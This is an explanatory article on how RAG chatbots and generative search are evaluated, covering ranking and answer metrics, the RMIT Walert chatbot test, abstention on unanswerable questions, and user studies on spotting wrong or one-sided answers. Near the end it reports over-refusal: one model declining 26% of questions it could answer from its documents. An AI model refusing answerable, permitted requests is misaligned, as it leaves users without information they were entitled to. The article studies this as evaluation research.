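# Damiano Spina on evaluating LLM-powered chatbots and generative search systems

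## Why are the usual measures of search quality not enough for systems that write answers?

Damiano Spina is a Senior Lecturer in the School of Computing Technologies at RMIT University in Melbourne, Australia. He is an Associate Investigator at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), an Australian research centre. His field is information retrieval (IR), the study of search systems and how to measure them. *Dr. Damiano Spina* (RMIT University) lists among his main interests how people interact with search systems, including voice assistants, and how to evaluate those systems. Since 2023, he and his co-authors, who often lead the work, have built and tested several systems that write an answer to a question instead of listing documents.

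A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of results, and the user opens a few, compares them and works out the answer. Newer systems leave that last step to a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that can write answers to questions. Information retrieval (IR) researchers have decades of practice in scoring ranked lists, but the written answer needs scoring too, because it can be poor even when the list is good.

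### Scoring a ranked list

Researchers usually compare search systems using test collections. Many of the best-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has sponsored since the early 1990s. *Don’t Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes a TREC collection as having three parts: a fixed set of documents, a set of topics that each spell out what a searcher wants to know, and relevance judgments, which record the documents a system should return for each topic.

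Once people have made the judgments, any research group can run a new system on the same topics and score it without recruiting users. But one set of judgments has to represent everyone who might have asked the question, and the scores can mislead if the assessors missed many relevant documents.

Judgments can also have grades. In *Walert*, Pathiyan Cherumanal, Magnossão de Paula and colleagues (2024) built a small collection to test a chatbot, also called Walert, that answered questions about computer science degrees at RMIT. They labelled a passage 2 if it contained the complete answer and 1 if it contained part of it, and counted every other passage as 0.

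To turn such labels into a score, the Walert team used Normalized Discounted Cumulative Gain (NDCG). It runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant items come first. For the top k results, the calculation is:

DCG@k = rel₁/log₂(2) + rel₂/log₂(3) + … + relₖ/log₂(k + 1)

NDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k

Here relᵢ is the label of the passage at rank i, and IDCG@k is the DCG of the best possible ordering. The logarithm shrinks the contribution of lower ranks, on the assumption that people seldom look that far down. Suppose a system returns three passages with the labels 1, 0 and 2, in that order:

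| Rank | Divisor | Label returned | Contribution | Label in ideal order | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 2.00 | | 2.63 |

NDCG@3 is 2.00 divided by 2.63, or 0.76. The system found both useful passages but put the better one last. Swapping the first and third passages would raise the score to 0.95.

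The formula is undefined for an unanswerable question, one whose answer is not in the documents, because it divides by the ideal DCG, which is then zero. For such questions, the Walert team counted how often the system returned nothing or replied that it had no answer.

### Two stages that can fail separately

One version of Walert used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the design behind most systems of this kind. In the retrieval stage, a search component ranks passages from a document collection by their relevance to the user's question. In the generation stage, the system puts the question and the top few passages into a prompt, and an LLM writes an answer from those passages.

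A question from the Walert collection shows how retrieval quality can differ from answer quality. A prospective student asks whether the transfer from an associate degree to a bachelor's degree is automatic. It is not, because students have to apply when they are close to finishing the associate degree. If the retrieval stage ranks the passage with this answer first, NDCG@1 is a perfect 1, but the LLM may still garble the passage and tell the student that the transfer is automatic. If the retrieval stage misses the passage, the LLM may still produce the right answer by chance or from its training data, but nothing in the retrieved passages supports that answer.

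Mismatches between the quality of the retrieved passages and the quality of the answer are common in both directions. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted test questions by whether the passages held enough information to answer them. Models did better when the passages were sufficient, but when they failed on those questions, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. They also answered a large portion of questions correctly when the passages were not sufficient. Today's models are stronger than the ones in that study, so the rates have probably changed, but a score for the list of passages still cannot replace a score for the answer, or vice versa.

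### Scoring the written answer

Evaluators traditionally score an answer automatically by comparing it with a reference answer, which they treat as correct. Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of such scores for summaries. They count the words or word sequences that a machine's text shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words. Its recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer, and its precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

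Suppose the reference answer to the student's question is "No, it is not automatic" and the chatbot replies "Yes, it is automatic". The two share the words "it", "is" and "automatic", so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and F1 is 0.67. The reply gets a respectable score even though it is the opposite of the truth. A correct reply such as "Students must apply" shares no words with the reference and scores zero.

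This weakness has been known since at least 2019, when *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* pointed out that a few added negations can reverse a summary's meaning while its ROUGE score stays high, and that a faithful paraphrase can score low. The second error may do more damage in practice. For *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three annotators judged 200 answers that an LLM had given to real search queries. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest word sequence that two texts share. This caught 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Overall agreement with the annotators was 0.142, against 0.723 for an LLM instructed to judge the answers. The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and the LLM disagreed, so the gap is probably wider than in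 ordinary use.

BERTScore was an attempt to get past word matching. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, gave the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". Older overlap measures prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the latter means the same thing. BERTScore instead uses a language model to turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It then pairs every token with the most similar token in the other text, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Recall is the average similarity over the tokens of the reference x, and precision is the average over the tokens of the answer y:

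Recall = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Precision = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 combines precision and recall as before. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 machine translation and image captioning systems and found that it tracked human ratings better than existing measures did.

BERTScore recognizes that "imported" and "foreign" are similar in meaning. It reacts much less to "not", because every other token in a negated sentence still has a close match in the original. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) reviewed several experiments in which BERTScore and similar measures stayed high after a sentence had been negated. They trained a related measure, BLEURT, to react to negation, so the flaw is partly fixable. But even a repaired measure only compares an answer with a reference, so it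 can't show whether the answer came from the retrieved passages.

### Keeping the old measures and adding to them

Despite such problems, Spina and his co-authors still see a use for the old measures. In the Walert paper, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues criticised recent RAG studies for a "lack of ranking evaluation". Without a score for the ranking, a developer who sees a bad answer cannot tell whether to fix the search component or the LLM.

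The same paper calls for further research on measures "beyond BERTScore and ROUGE" to establish whether generated answers are valid. It also mentions measures for truncated rankings, which Spina had written about with Enrique Amigó and Stefano Mizzaro in 2022. These matter for RAG because someone has to decide how many passages to pass to the LLM, and NDCG was not designed to determine where a list should stop. The team continued to report NDCG, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore together.

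In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, including Spina, write that measures like ROUGE and NDCG "fail to fully capture" the context of a conversation, its coherence over several turns and the user's overall experience. They list many other qualities that an evaluation might cover, including credibility, verifiability, transparency about sources and conciseness. They also warn against simply asking users to rate these qualities, because people understand the terms differently. Their own user studies therefore planted known faults in answers and examined how the ratings changed.

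Adding measures creates its own problems. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports NDCG for the top ten passages, word-matching scores for the answer, and a score for faithfulness, meaning how far the retrieved passages support the answer's claims. This is close to what the Walert team wanted. But the researchers dropped another new measure, which relied on an LLM's judgment, because it proved systematically unreliable, and they left out one more because it duplicated the faithfulness score.

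The usual measures were never a perfect guide to conventional search either. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues describe most information retrieval (IR) evaluations as a drastic simplification of what users experience, and ask whether a better score means a better system. IR researchers have long debated this. In *Preaching to the ChoIR*, Demartini, Hauff and colleagues, including Spina, say AI developers now face problems that IR researchers faced 25 years ago, such as unreliable benchmarks and results that outsiders cannot reproduce. They urge IR researchers to pass on what they learned.

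### Should NDCG itself change?

*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), a more radical proposal from outside Spina's group, argues that NDCG assumes a human reader and gives misleading results when retrieved passages go to an LLM.

One reason the team gives is that the usual measures give less weight to results lower in the ranking. This suits people, who read from the top and stop, but an LLM takes in all the passages at once. When the team moved a single relevant passage down a list, NDCG fell steadily, but the LLM's accuracy dropped when the passage was in the middle and recovered as it neared the end.

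Their other reason is that NDCG treats all irrelevant passages as equally harmless, but an LLM may use irrelevant passages that a person would skip. One of the unanswerable questions in the Walert collection, which asks when applications for program transfer open, could cause this kind of error. A passage that explains how to transfer but gives no date is labelled irrelevant, just like a passage on a different subject, yet it is far more likely to lead an LLM to invent a date. Trappolini and colleagues tested the effect by giving six LLMs one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the irrelevant passages were strongly distracting than when they were weakly distracting. Ranking measures such as NDCG would score both cases the same.

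Their alternative replaces the relevance label with a passage's utility to a particular LLM. They show the model one passage, tell it to decline if the answer is not there, and read off the probability that it will decline:

u = R × (1 − probability of declining)

R is +1 if the passage contains the answer and −1 if it does not. A relevant passage that the model can use gets a utility near 1, and a dangerous distractor gets one near −1. The simpler version of their measure, Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG), ignores rank:

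UDCG = σ( (1/k) Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) Σ u⁻ )

The sums of the positive utilities (u⁺) and negative utilities (u⁻) run over the k retrieved passages. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and γ, which the team set at 1/3, controls the weight of distraction. For a list with one relevant passage of utility 0.9 and two irrelevant ones, UDCG is 0.57 if the irrelevant passages are weak distractors (−0.1 each) and 0.52 if they are strong ones (−0.9 each). The gap looks small because, with this γ, scores can only range from about 0.42 to 0.73. UDCG is a tool for comparing lists, and a single score means little by itself.

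To test UDCG, the team created ten sets of five passages for each question and had the LLMs answer from each set. A good measure should rank sets that led to correct answers first, then those where the model declined, then those that led to wrong answers. The paper reports that UDCG's correlation with this ideal order was up to 36% higher than NDCG's, or 10 points. Across the thirty combinations of model and dataset, the correlation averages 0.54 for NDCG and 0.64 for UDCG, which confirms the 10 points but is a relative gain of about 18%, not 36%.

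Precision, a much older measure, also did well. Here it is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and it averages 0.58 and beats NDCG in all thirty combinations. Ignoring rank and keeping the ordinary labels therefore achieves roughly a third of UDCG's advantage. A version of UDCG with trained weights for each position hardly improved on the simple one, which also suggests that order matters little here. One limitation of the experiment is that an answer counted as correct only if the set contained at least one relevant passage, which guarantees some correlation for any measure based on relevance.

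The idea that retrieval for LLMs needs its own measures has since spread. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls standard IR metrics "insufficient proxies for utility". *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a tutorial, defines utility as the extent to which retrieved information improves the generated answer, and distinguishes utility for LLMs in general from utility for one specific LLM. UDCG measures utility for one specific LLM, which seems to be its biggest drawback. Human relevance labels can be reused for years and with any system, but utilities have to be recomputed for each new model. Developers can do this only if they can see the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal.

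Distraction may also become less of a problem as models improve. For this reason, *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) does not penalize distractors, though it accepts that rank matters little. It proposes measuring what share of the useful evidence available for a question was retrieved, and recommends a measure like UDCG only for models that are easily misled.

Trappolini and colleagues share the Walert team's main concern. They object to judging a RAG system by its final answers alone, because that hides what the retrieval stage contributed. They still want to score that stage, but with a different measure.

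## How was the Walert chatbot tested, and what did the test show?

RMIT's School of Computing Technologies keeps a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) from incoming students, with answers. In 2023 Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues used this list to build Walert, a voice assistant. They wanted to show practitioners how to evaluate a chatbot, because many often overlook methods that IR researchers take for granted. They built one version that returned stored answers and another that used RAG, and gave both the same questions.

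### The test questions

The test collection has 120 passages from the FAQ and 106 questions, which fall into three groups:

- **Known (84 questions).** One FAQ entry contains the whole answer, as with the question about transferring from an associate degree. The reference answer is the FAQ passage itself, word for word.
- **Inferred (12 questions).** The answer is spread over several passages. To say what the final year of the computer science program includes, a system has to combine a passage comparing it with software engineering and another about a compulsory project with an industry partner. The team wrote these reference answers by hand.
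- **Unanswerable (10 questions).** A student might well ask the question, but the FAQ does not cover it. An example is when applications for program transfer open. The reference answer is "I'm sorry, I don't have an answer."

The 84 known questions include several rewordings of each FAQ question, so they cover fewer than 84 topics. The team included the rewordings because people ask for the same thing in different ways.

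### The two versions

The first version is intent-based. An intent is one of a fixed set of requests that a system can recognize. The team built this version with Amazon's tools for the Alexa assistant, making each FAQ question an intent and attaching the FAQ's answer. When someone speaks, the software transcribes the words, looks for a matching intent and reads out the stored answer word for word, though it may choose the wrong one.

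Alexa needs several examples of how people phrase each intent. The team had Falcon-7B, a small open LLM, write up to eight paraphrases of every FAQ question and kept five, which gave each intent six training examples including the original question. This was the LLM's only role in the intent-based version, so users never heard anything it wrote.

In the RAG version, Falcon-7B wrote the answers. The team tried two ways of finding passages for it, BM25 and dense retrieval. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. Dense retrieval turns the question and the passages into vectors and ranks the passages by similarity, so it can find relevant passages that are worded differently from the question. Falcon-7B received the top one, three or five passages, with an instruction to reply "NA" if they were unrelated to the question. The team hosted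 the model themselves to avoid passing sensitive data to an outside company.

Visitors to RMIT's Open Day in August 2023 talked to the intent-based version through an Amazon Echo speaker. The team left a live trial of the RAG version for later.

### What the scores show

Neither version was better on every type of question:

| Version | Known: NDCG | Known: ROUGE-1 | Inferred: NDCG | Inferred: BERTScore | Unanswerable: declined |
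|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-based | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.083 | 0.332 | 80% |
| RAG, BM25, 1 passage | 0.512 | 0.179 | 0.167 | 0.493 | 0% |
| RAG, BM25, 5 passages | 0.473 | 0.209 | 0.329 | 0.447 | 10% |
| RAG, dense, 1 passage | 0.691 | 0.193 | 0.250 | 0.513 | 10% |
| RAG, dense, 5 passages | 0.581 | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.476 | 20% |

On known questions, dense retrieval with one passage was slightly better than the intent-based version at finding the right passage, but its ROUGE-1 score was less than a third of the intent-based version's. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues conclude that the intent-based version performs significantly better on these questions. The test's design suggests a more cautious reading, because the reference answer is the stored passage, so the intent-based version gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score whenever it picks the right intent. Its NDCG of 0.643 corresponds to 54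 correct picks out of 84, which alone would produce a ROUGE-1 score of 0.643. The actual score is 0.671, so for the intent-based version the answer score adds almost no information to the retrieval score.

Falcon-7B, by contrast, lost points whenever it reworded a passage, even if the meaning stayed the same. Some of its answers were probably bad, but the overlap scores can't show how many. The gap is smaller on BERTScore (0.771 against 0.545), but the bias remains because an exact copy still gets the top score. The intent-based version also had an advantage because its training examples included the original FAQ questions, some of which were also in the test.

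A similar problem affects the answer scores for unanswerable questions. The team prompted Falcon-7B to decline by answering "NA", which shares no words with the reference answer. With three or five passages from dense retrieval, the RAG version declined two of the ten questions but averaged 0.045 on ROUGE-1. If the team had counted "NA" as equivalent to the reference answer, the average would have been at least 0.2. The percentage of questions declined is a better measure, but it is imprecise with only ten questions. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Even so, the difference between the versions is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

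In the text, BM25 with three passages is the best retriever for inferred questions, but in the table its NDCG is 0.256, against 0.329 with five passages. The text's claim that Falcon-7B tended to write better answers from fewer passages holds for inferred questions but not for known ones, where scores rose when the model got three passages instead of one. With either retriever, the answer scores were the same to three decimal places with three passages as with five. Either the two extra passages made no difference to the answers, or something such as a limit on prompt length kept them from reaching the model.

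### Scoring a list that stops early

The team also used NDCG to compare lists of different lengths, and concluded that one passage worked best for known questions. NDCG is a poor basis for that conclusion. If a question has only one relevant passage, a longer list can never lower the score. The scores fell from 0.691 to 0.581 with dense retrieval as the lists got longer, so some questions probably had several relevant passages. NDCG would then have scored the longer list against a longer ideal list, even though the passage in first place was the same.

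NDCG doesn't penalise a system for returning too long a list, or give a score to one that rightly returns nothing. In *Quit While Ahead*, Liu, Moffat and colleagues (2016) proposed fixing this by adding an imaginary final item to every list to mark where the system stopped. If the collection contains no relevant documents, this item has a gain of 1. Otherwise, its gain is the share of the available relevance that the system has already retrieved. They then calculate NDCG as usual, with the extra item included. An empty list gets a perfect 1 on an unanswerable question, and every irrelevant document lowers the score by pushing the final item further down.

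Spina had worked on the problem before Walert. Amigó, Giner and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Account of Effectiveness Evaluation and Ranking Fusion*, a paper he co-wrote, compared measures against five formal requirements. One of them is that adding irrelevant documents to the end of a list must lower its score. None of the popular measures they considered met it. Their own measure, Observational Information Effectiveness (OIE), does:

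OIE = H(r) + H(g) − β × H(r, g)

Here r is the system's ranking and g is the set of human labels. H(r) is an average over all documents in the collection. Each document contributes the negative logarithm of the fraction of documents that rank at least as high as it does, counting itself. This value is large for a document near the top and zero for one that the system did not return. H(g) applies the same calculation to the labels, and the fraction in H(r, g) counts only documents that do at least as well in both the ranking and the labels. An irrelevant document at the end of the list adds the same amount to H(r) and H(r, g). Since β is greater than 1, the score loses more through H(r, g) than it gains through H(r), so it falls.

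The table below applies the three measures to a collection of 120 passages, the same size as Walert's. The answerable question has one relevant passage. β is 1.2, as in the 2018 experiment, and the logarithms are base 2. The OIE scores are multiplied by 120 to make them easier to read.

| Question | Passages returned | NDCG | NDCG, adjusted by Liu and colleagues | OIE × 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
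| Answerable | None | 0 | 0 | −1.38 |
| Answerable | The relevant one | 1 | 1 | 5.53 |
| Answerable | The relevant one, then four irrelevant | 1 | 0.83 | 1.38 |
| Unanswerable | None | Undefined | 1 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | One irrelevant | Undefined | 0.63 | −1.38 |
| Unanswerable | Five irrelevant | Undefined | 0.36 | −5.53 |

Both alternatives reward a system for returning nothing when there is nothing to find. OIE penalizes padding much more heavily. It also has no fixed maximum, so averages over different questions are awkward to interpret.

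Amigó, Mizzaro and Spina (2022) returned to the subject in *Ranking Interruptus* and again found that OIE was the only measure to satisfy all their formal requirements. In experiments on nine TREC datasets, the most suitable measures were OIE and an extended version of Rank-Biased Precision. Rank-Biased Precision assumes that a reader moves on to each next result with a fixed probability, and the extension adds a penalty for the effort of reading irrelevant documents. The Walert team planned to explore measures of this kind.

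Even with a suitable measure, a system needs a way to decide when to return nothing. Relevance scores are the obvious basis for a cut-off, with the system returning nothing if even the best passage scores low, but passages about program transfer will score well on a question about transfer dates even if they don't give the dates. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested how well relevance scores separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones on the same topic. On a common test set, two types of scorer got 0.69 and 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A model trained to spot missing answers got 0.86 but came last on a second test set. Developers would have to tune any such cut-off on their own questions.

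### Does better retrieval lead to better answers?

In the Walert test, better retrieval hardly improved the answers. With one retrieved passage, dense retrieval beat BM25 by 0.18 in NDCG on known questions, but the answers were only 0.009 better in BERTScore. Later experiments with a stronger LLM showed a clearer benefit.

In *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025) had Llama-3-8B answer search queries with and without retrieved passages. They defined the passages' utility as the relative improvement in the answer. On 6,980 queries, five passages from BM25 improved the answers by 6.2% on average. When a stronger model, MonoT5, reordered BM25's results, the improvement was 9.4%. MonoT5's passages were often about as useful as passages that people had judged relevant, which suggests that better ranking eventually stops improving the answers.

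The correlation between NDCG and utility was much weaker for individual queries. It was positive but small, and it shrank as the number of passages grew. Some lists with high NDCG scores barely improved the answer, though the researchers saw no sign of poor lists leading to large improvements. The study measured an answer's quality by its BERTScore similarity to relevant passages, which is a weakness because, as with Walert, it favours answers that stay close to the source text. Tian and colleagues cite the Walert paper on the limits of BERTScore.

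The same researchers later used a test set with short human reference answers, which avoids this problem. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested Llama-3-8B on 3,610 questions, with two passages for each. The model's average F1 score was 0.33 with BM25, 0.40 with MonoT5 and 0.48 with E5, a dense retriever. Better retrievers helped on average, but a relevant passage could still make an answer worse. Without passages, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the winner of the most NBA MVP awards, but it answered incorrectly after reading a relevant passage that described a player's record six awards without naming him.

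A developer can therefore use ranking scores to choose a retriever, but they poorly predict which answers will be good. Both studies used one small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be less affected by an incomplete passage.

### How well do current models decline?

Walert's RAG version declined at most two of ten unanswerable questions. That result is now mainly of historical interest because it used Falcon-7B, a weak model even for its time. Newer models are much better at declining such questions, but they still sometimes fail to.

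In *DeclineCraft* (2026), Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro tested 27 LLMs on questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025. For 300 of the questions, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives, the answer appeared only on pages created later. The researchers measured how often each model correctly responded that it lacked the answer. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with this rate, although larger models answered the answerable questions more accurately. *Abstain-R1* (2026) likewise found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. It also found that training specifically for this task helped.

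A common error in *DeclineCraft* was denying that the item existed. A model with information about leather, iron, gold and diamond armor answered that copper armor was not in the game and therefore gave no protection. A chatbot for students could make the same mistake about a degree that the university introduced after last updating its FAQ.

Retrieval had mixed effects. Compared with no retrieval, a single search made almost all the models more likely to decline questions they could not answer. Letting them search again when they judged the passages insufficient usually made them less likely to decline. Doubling the number of passages usually had the same effect, as did rewriting the query and reordering the results, two standard ways to improve a ranking. More elaborate retrieval can thus make a system worse at declining, and a score for answerable questions alone would not show this.

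Questions like Walert's, which are on topic but not covered by the documents, are harder to handle than off-topic ones. The RAG system in *Signed but Steerable* declined 99% of questions unrelated to its documents, but only 66% of unanswerable questions on the same topics.

The wording of a model's instructions also affects how often it makes unsupported claims. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models three-part questions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score they need and whether their average grade is high enough. Without guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and point out any part it did not cover,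 the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

Small models have probably improved a good deal, since Llama 3.1 8B is close to Falcon-7B in size, but the two tests are too different to compare directly. Walert's instruction was also weaker. It required the model to decline if the passages were unrelated to the question. A passage about how to transfer is related to a question about transfer dates, so a model could follow the instruction exactly and still try to answer.

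The main remaining error in Mohammadi's test was overstatement. For example, a model might answer that the required English score is 6.5 when the material gave that requirement only for most programmes. The test had only 30 cases, all written by one person, and the count of such errors depended heavily on which LLM judge did the scoring. The test also showed that RAGAS, a popular faithfulness score, treated statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported claims, so a developer who relied on it would penalize the chatbot for correctly declining to answer.

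A system can also decline too often. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined 26% of the questions it could have answered from the documents, versus 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Walert team did not report how often Walert did this, so part of the intent-based version's 80% may come from a general tendency to decline. Its scores on inferred questions also support this explanation. They are about as low as the scores Falcon-7B's attempted answers got when compared with "I'm sorry, I don't have an answer", as one would expect if the intent-based version had declined most of the inferred questions too.

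## Can people tell when a generated answer is wrong or one-sided?

The Walert team could score answers because they had a reference answer for every question. Someone who asks a chatbot a real question has nothing to compare the reply with. Developers can still ask users to rate answers, but the ratings only measure quality if users notice when an answer is bad. In September and October 2023, Łajewska and colleagues tested whether people notice, using two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One study covered factual errors and the other covered one-sided answers.

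### How the team planted the faults

Each study used ten questions from TREC's collections for conversational search. The team had GPT-3.5 summarize the most relevant passages for each question, then edited each summary by hand to make several versions of the answer. Each participant saw only one version of each answer, so the planted differences would not stand out.

The factual study used four kinds of answer: correct with a valid source, correct without a source, wrong with an invalid source, and wrong without a source. One question asked where to combine mountain hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina. The wrong one recommended Penedès in Catalonia and praised its "exceptional Malbec wine production", although the region produces no Malbec. The version with a source linked to a real page about wine tours in Penedès that looked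 relevant but did not support the claim.

The viewpoints study had three types of answer. One covered several viewpoints equally, another mentioned several but elaborated on only one, and the last gave a single viewpoint. For a question about how Watergate affected Richard Nixon's legacy, the balanced answer described both his disgrace and his later partial rehabilitation as an elder statesman, while the single-viewpoint answer covered only the disgrace.

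Participants rated the answers on four-point scales. *Grounded and Transparent Response Generation for Conversational Information-Seeking Systems* (Łajewska, 2025) reproduces the questions. In the factual study, people rated how correct an answer was and how confident they were in its accuracy. In the viewpoints study, they rated the diversity of viewpoints, how transparently the answer presented them, and how balanced it was. Participants in both studies also rated their overall satisfaction and explained that rating in a comment.

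The team deliberately did not ask participants about the sources, because asking whether a link was valid would have prompted them to click it, which they might not do in ordinary use. Participants could still open the links, and the team relied on the confidence question to detect any effect.

### What people noticed

The 96 participants in the factual study rated 960 answers in total, and the 27 in the viewpoints study rated 270. The team analysed the ratings with ANOVA, a test of whether averages differ between groups by more than chance would explain, and treated p-values below 0.05 as significant. They called an effect small if it explained 1% to 6% of the variation in ratings, and medium if it explained 6% to 14%.

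| What the team varied | What people rated | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Factual correctness | 0.014 | – |
| Factual correctness | Confidence in accuracy | 0.244 | – |
| Factual correctness | Satisfaction | 0.306 | – |
| Source | Factual correctness | 0.664 | – |
| Source | Confidence in accuracy | 0.763 | – |
| Source | Satisfaction | 0.394 | – |
| Diversity of viewpoints | Diversity | below 0.001 | Medium |
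| Diversity of viewpoints | Transparency | below 0.001 | Medium |
| Diversity of viewpoints | Balance | below 0.001 | Small |
| Diversity of viewpoints | Satisfaction | below 0.001 | Small |

Łajewska and colleagues conclude that people did not recognize the factual errors, and that a missing or invalid source did not lower their confidence. The p-value of 0.014 in the first row conflicts with this because it is below the team's own threshold. If it is not a misprint, the effect is tiny, because with 960 ratings this p-value corresponds to about 0.5% of the variation. The evidence is also weaker than the p-value suggests, because the team added 60 participants to the original 36 after an analysis of the early results suggested that the study was too small, and testing again after adding people raises the risk of a false positive.

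The effect of the errors on the ratings varied significantly between questions, so people may have caught some errors and missed others. The study used only ten questions, so a different set could have produced a different overall result.

People who said they knew a topic were not measurably better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, although familiarity did affect how correct and satisfying people found the answers in general. Half of the answers had no sources, yet only 21 of the 960 comments complained about a missing source, and only 4 of those came with a low satisfaction rating.

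People noticed one-sidedness more easily than factual errors, and the effect was clear even with far fewer participants. One likely reason is that readers can see from the text that an account of Nixon's legacy contains nothing positive, whereas nothing in the Penedès answer reveals that the grape is wrong. The study cannot show whether people reacted to the number of viewpoints or to the balance between them, because it had three versions instead of the four needed to separate the two. This probably also explains why the p-values for balance alone are all exactly 1.

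The team acknowledge that they used few topics, single questions without follow-ups, and crowd workers who may not represent typical users. They also planted isolated errors that they considered easy to detect, so errors in real conversations may be harder to spot. But the participants had nothing at stake, and someone about to book a flight to Barcelona might have checked the Malbec claim more carefully.

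### Satisfaction follows what people believe

The paper's abstract says that satisfaction is "mostly associated with response diversity, not factual correctness", but the introduction says it is associated with factual correctness too. The detailed results support both statements, because the abstract is referring to actual correctness and the introduction to perceived correctness.

Satisfaction correlated with how correct people thought an answer was (0.63) and with their confidence in it (0.66). Whether the answer was actually correct made no significant difference to satisfaction. In the viewpoints study, satisfaction was related to both perceived and actual diversity. The abstract's claim therefore holds for the faults that the team planted, although it compares two studies with different questions and participants.

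People cared about correctness but were poor at judging it. Of the 133 comments that praised correctness, 126 came with high satisfaction, as did 178 of the 185 that praised qualities such as fluency, coherence and detail. A developer who measured only satisfaction could end up with a system that writes well but is often wrong.

### Do explanations help?

A system could tell people how far to trust an answer. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, tested such explanations with 160 participants, 16 in each of ten conditions. Eight conditions covered every combination of good or flawed answers, accurate or faulty explanations, and two formats. The other two had no explanations, one with good answers and one with flawed answers.

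The explanations covered the answer's source, the system's confidence and the answer's limitations. In one format, the confidence score was a percentage and the limitations were part of the text. In the other, the score looked like the signal bars on a phone and the limitations appeared as a warning label. The faulty versions went wrong in different ways:

| Explanation | Faulty version | Significantly different ratings? |
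|---|---|---|
| Source | A passage on the general topic that did not support the answer | No |
| Confidence | A low score for a good answer, or a high score for a flawed one | Yes |
| Limitations | An irrelevant warning, such as one about outdated information when the real problem was controversy | No |

Łajewska and colleagues conclude that people noticed wrong confidence scores but not the other faults. No participant commented that a source did not match its answer. The evidence about confidence scores is indirect, because participants rated how aware they were of the system's confidence, not whether the score was right. They gave this rating only once, at the end, yet the researchers tested whether it varied between the ten questions. The team therefore seem to have counted each person's rating ten times, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

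The format made no clear difference. People slightly preferred text for limitations and the visual display for confidence.

People rated answers with accurate explanations as more useful than answers with faulty ones, but they rated answers without explanations highest. The team suggest that explanations take effort to read, or that they make people more critical. If explanations do make people more critical, a lower rating may mean that the explanation worked, and a developer who relied on ratings would remove it.

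This experiment also complicates the earlier findings. Flawed answers did get significantly different ratings for correctness, perhaps because the team had picked topics that people knew. Ratings for fairness, which the team defined as freedom from bias, did not change. This may be because only some of the flawed answers were biased, while others had factual errors. Another possible reason is that people notice missing viewpoints mainly when they are asked about viewpoints.

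The team recommend further work on how people respond over time and in longer conversations. Their participants were probably more careful than ordinary users, because the team discarded 113 of 273 submissions for failing attention checks.

### Later evidence on sources and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and gave them answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Citations increased trust even when they were random, though valid ones increased it more. Five citations didn't increase trust more than one. An invalid source can only lower people's confidence if they look at it, and people checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. Those who checked trusted the answer less,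 but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

In the 2023 study, adding a source made no significant difference to confidence, but Ding and colleagues found that citations increase trust. They collected about three times as many ratings, so they could detect smaller effects.

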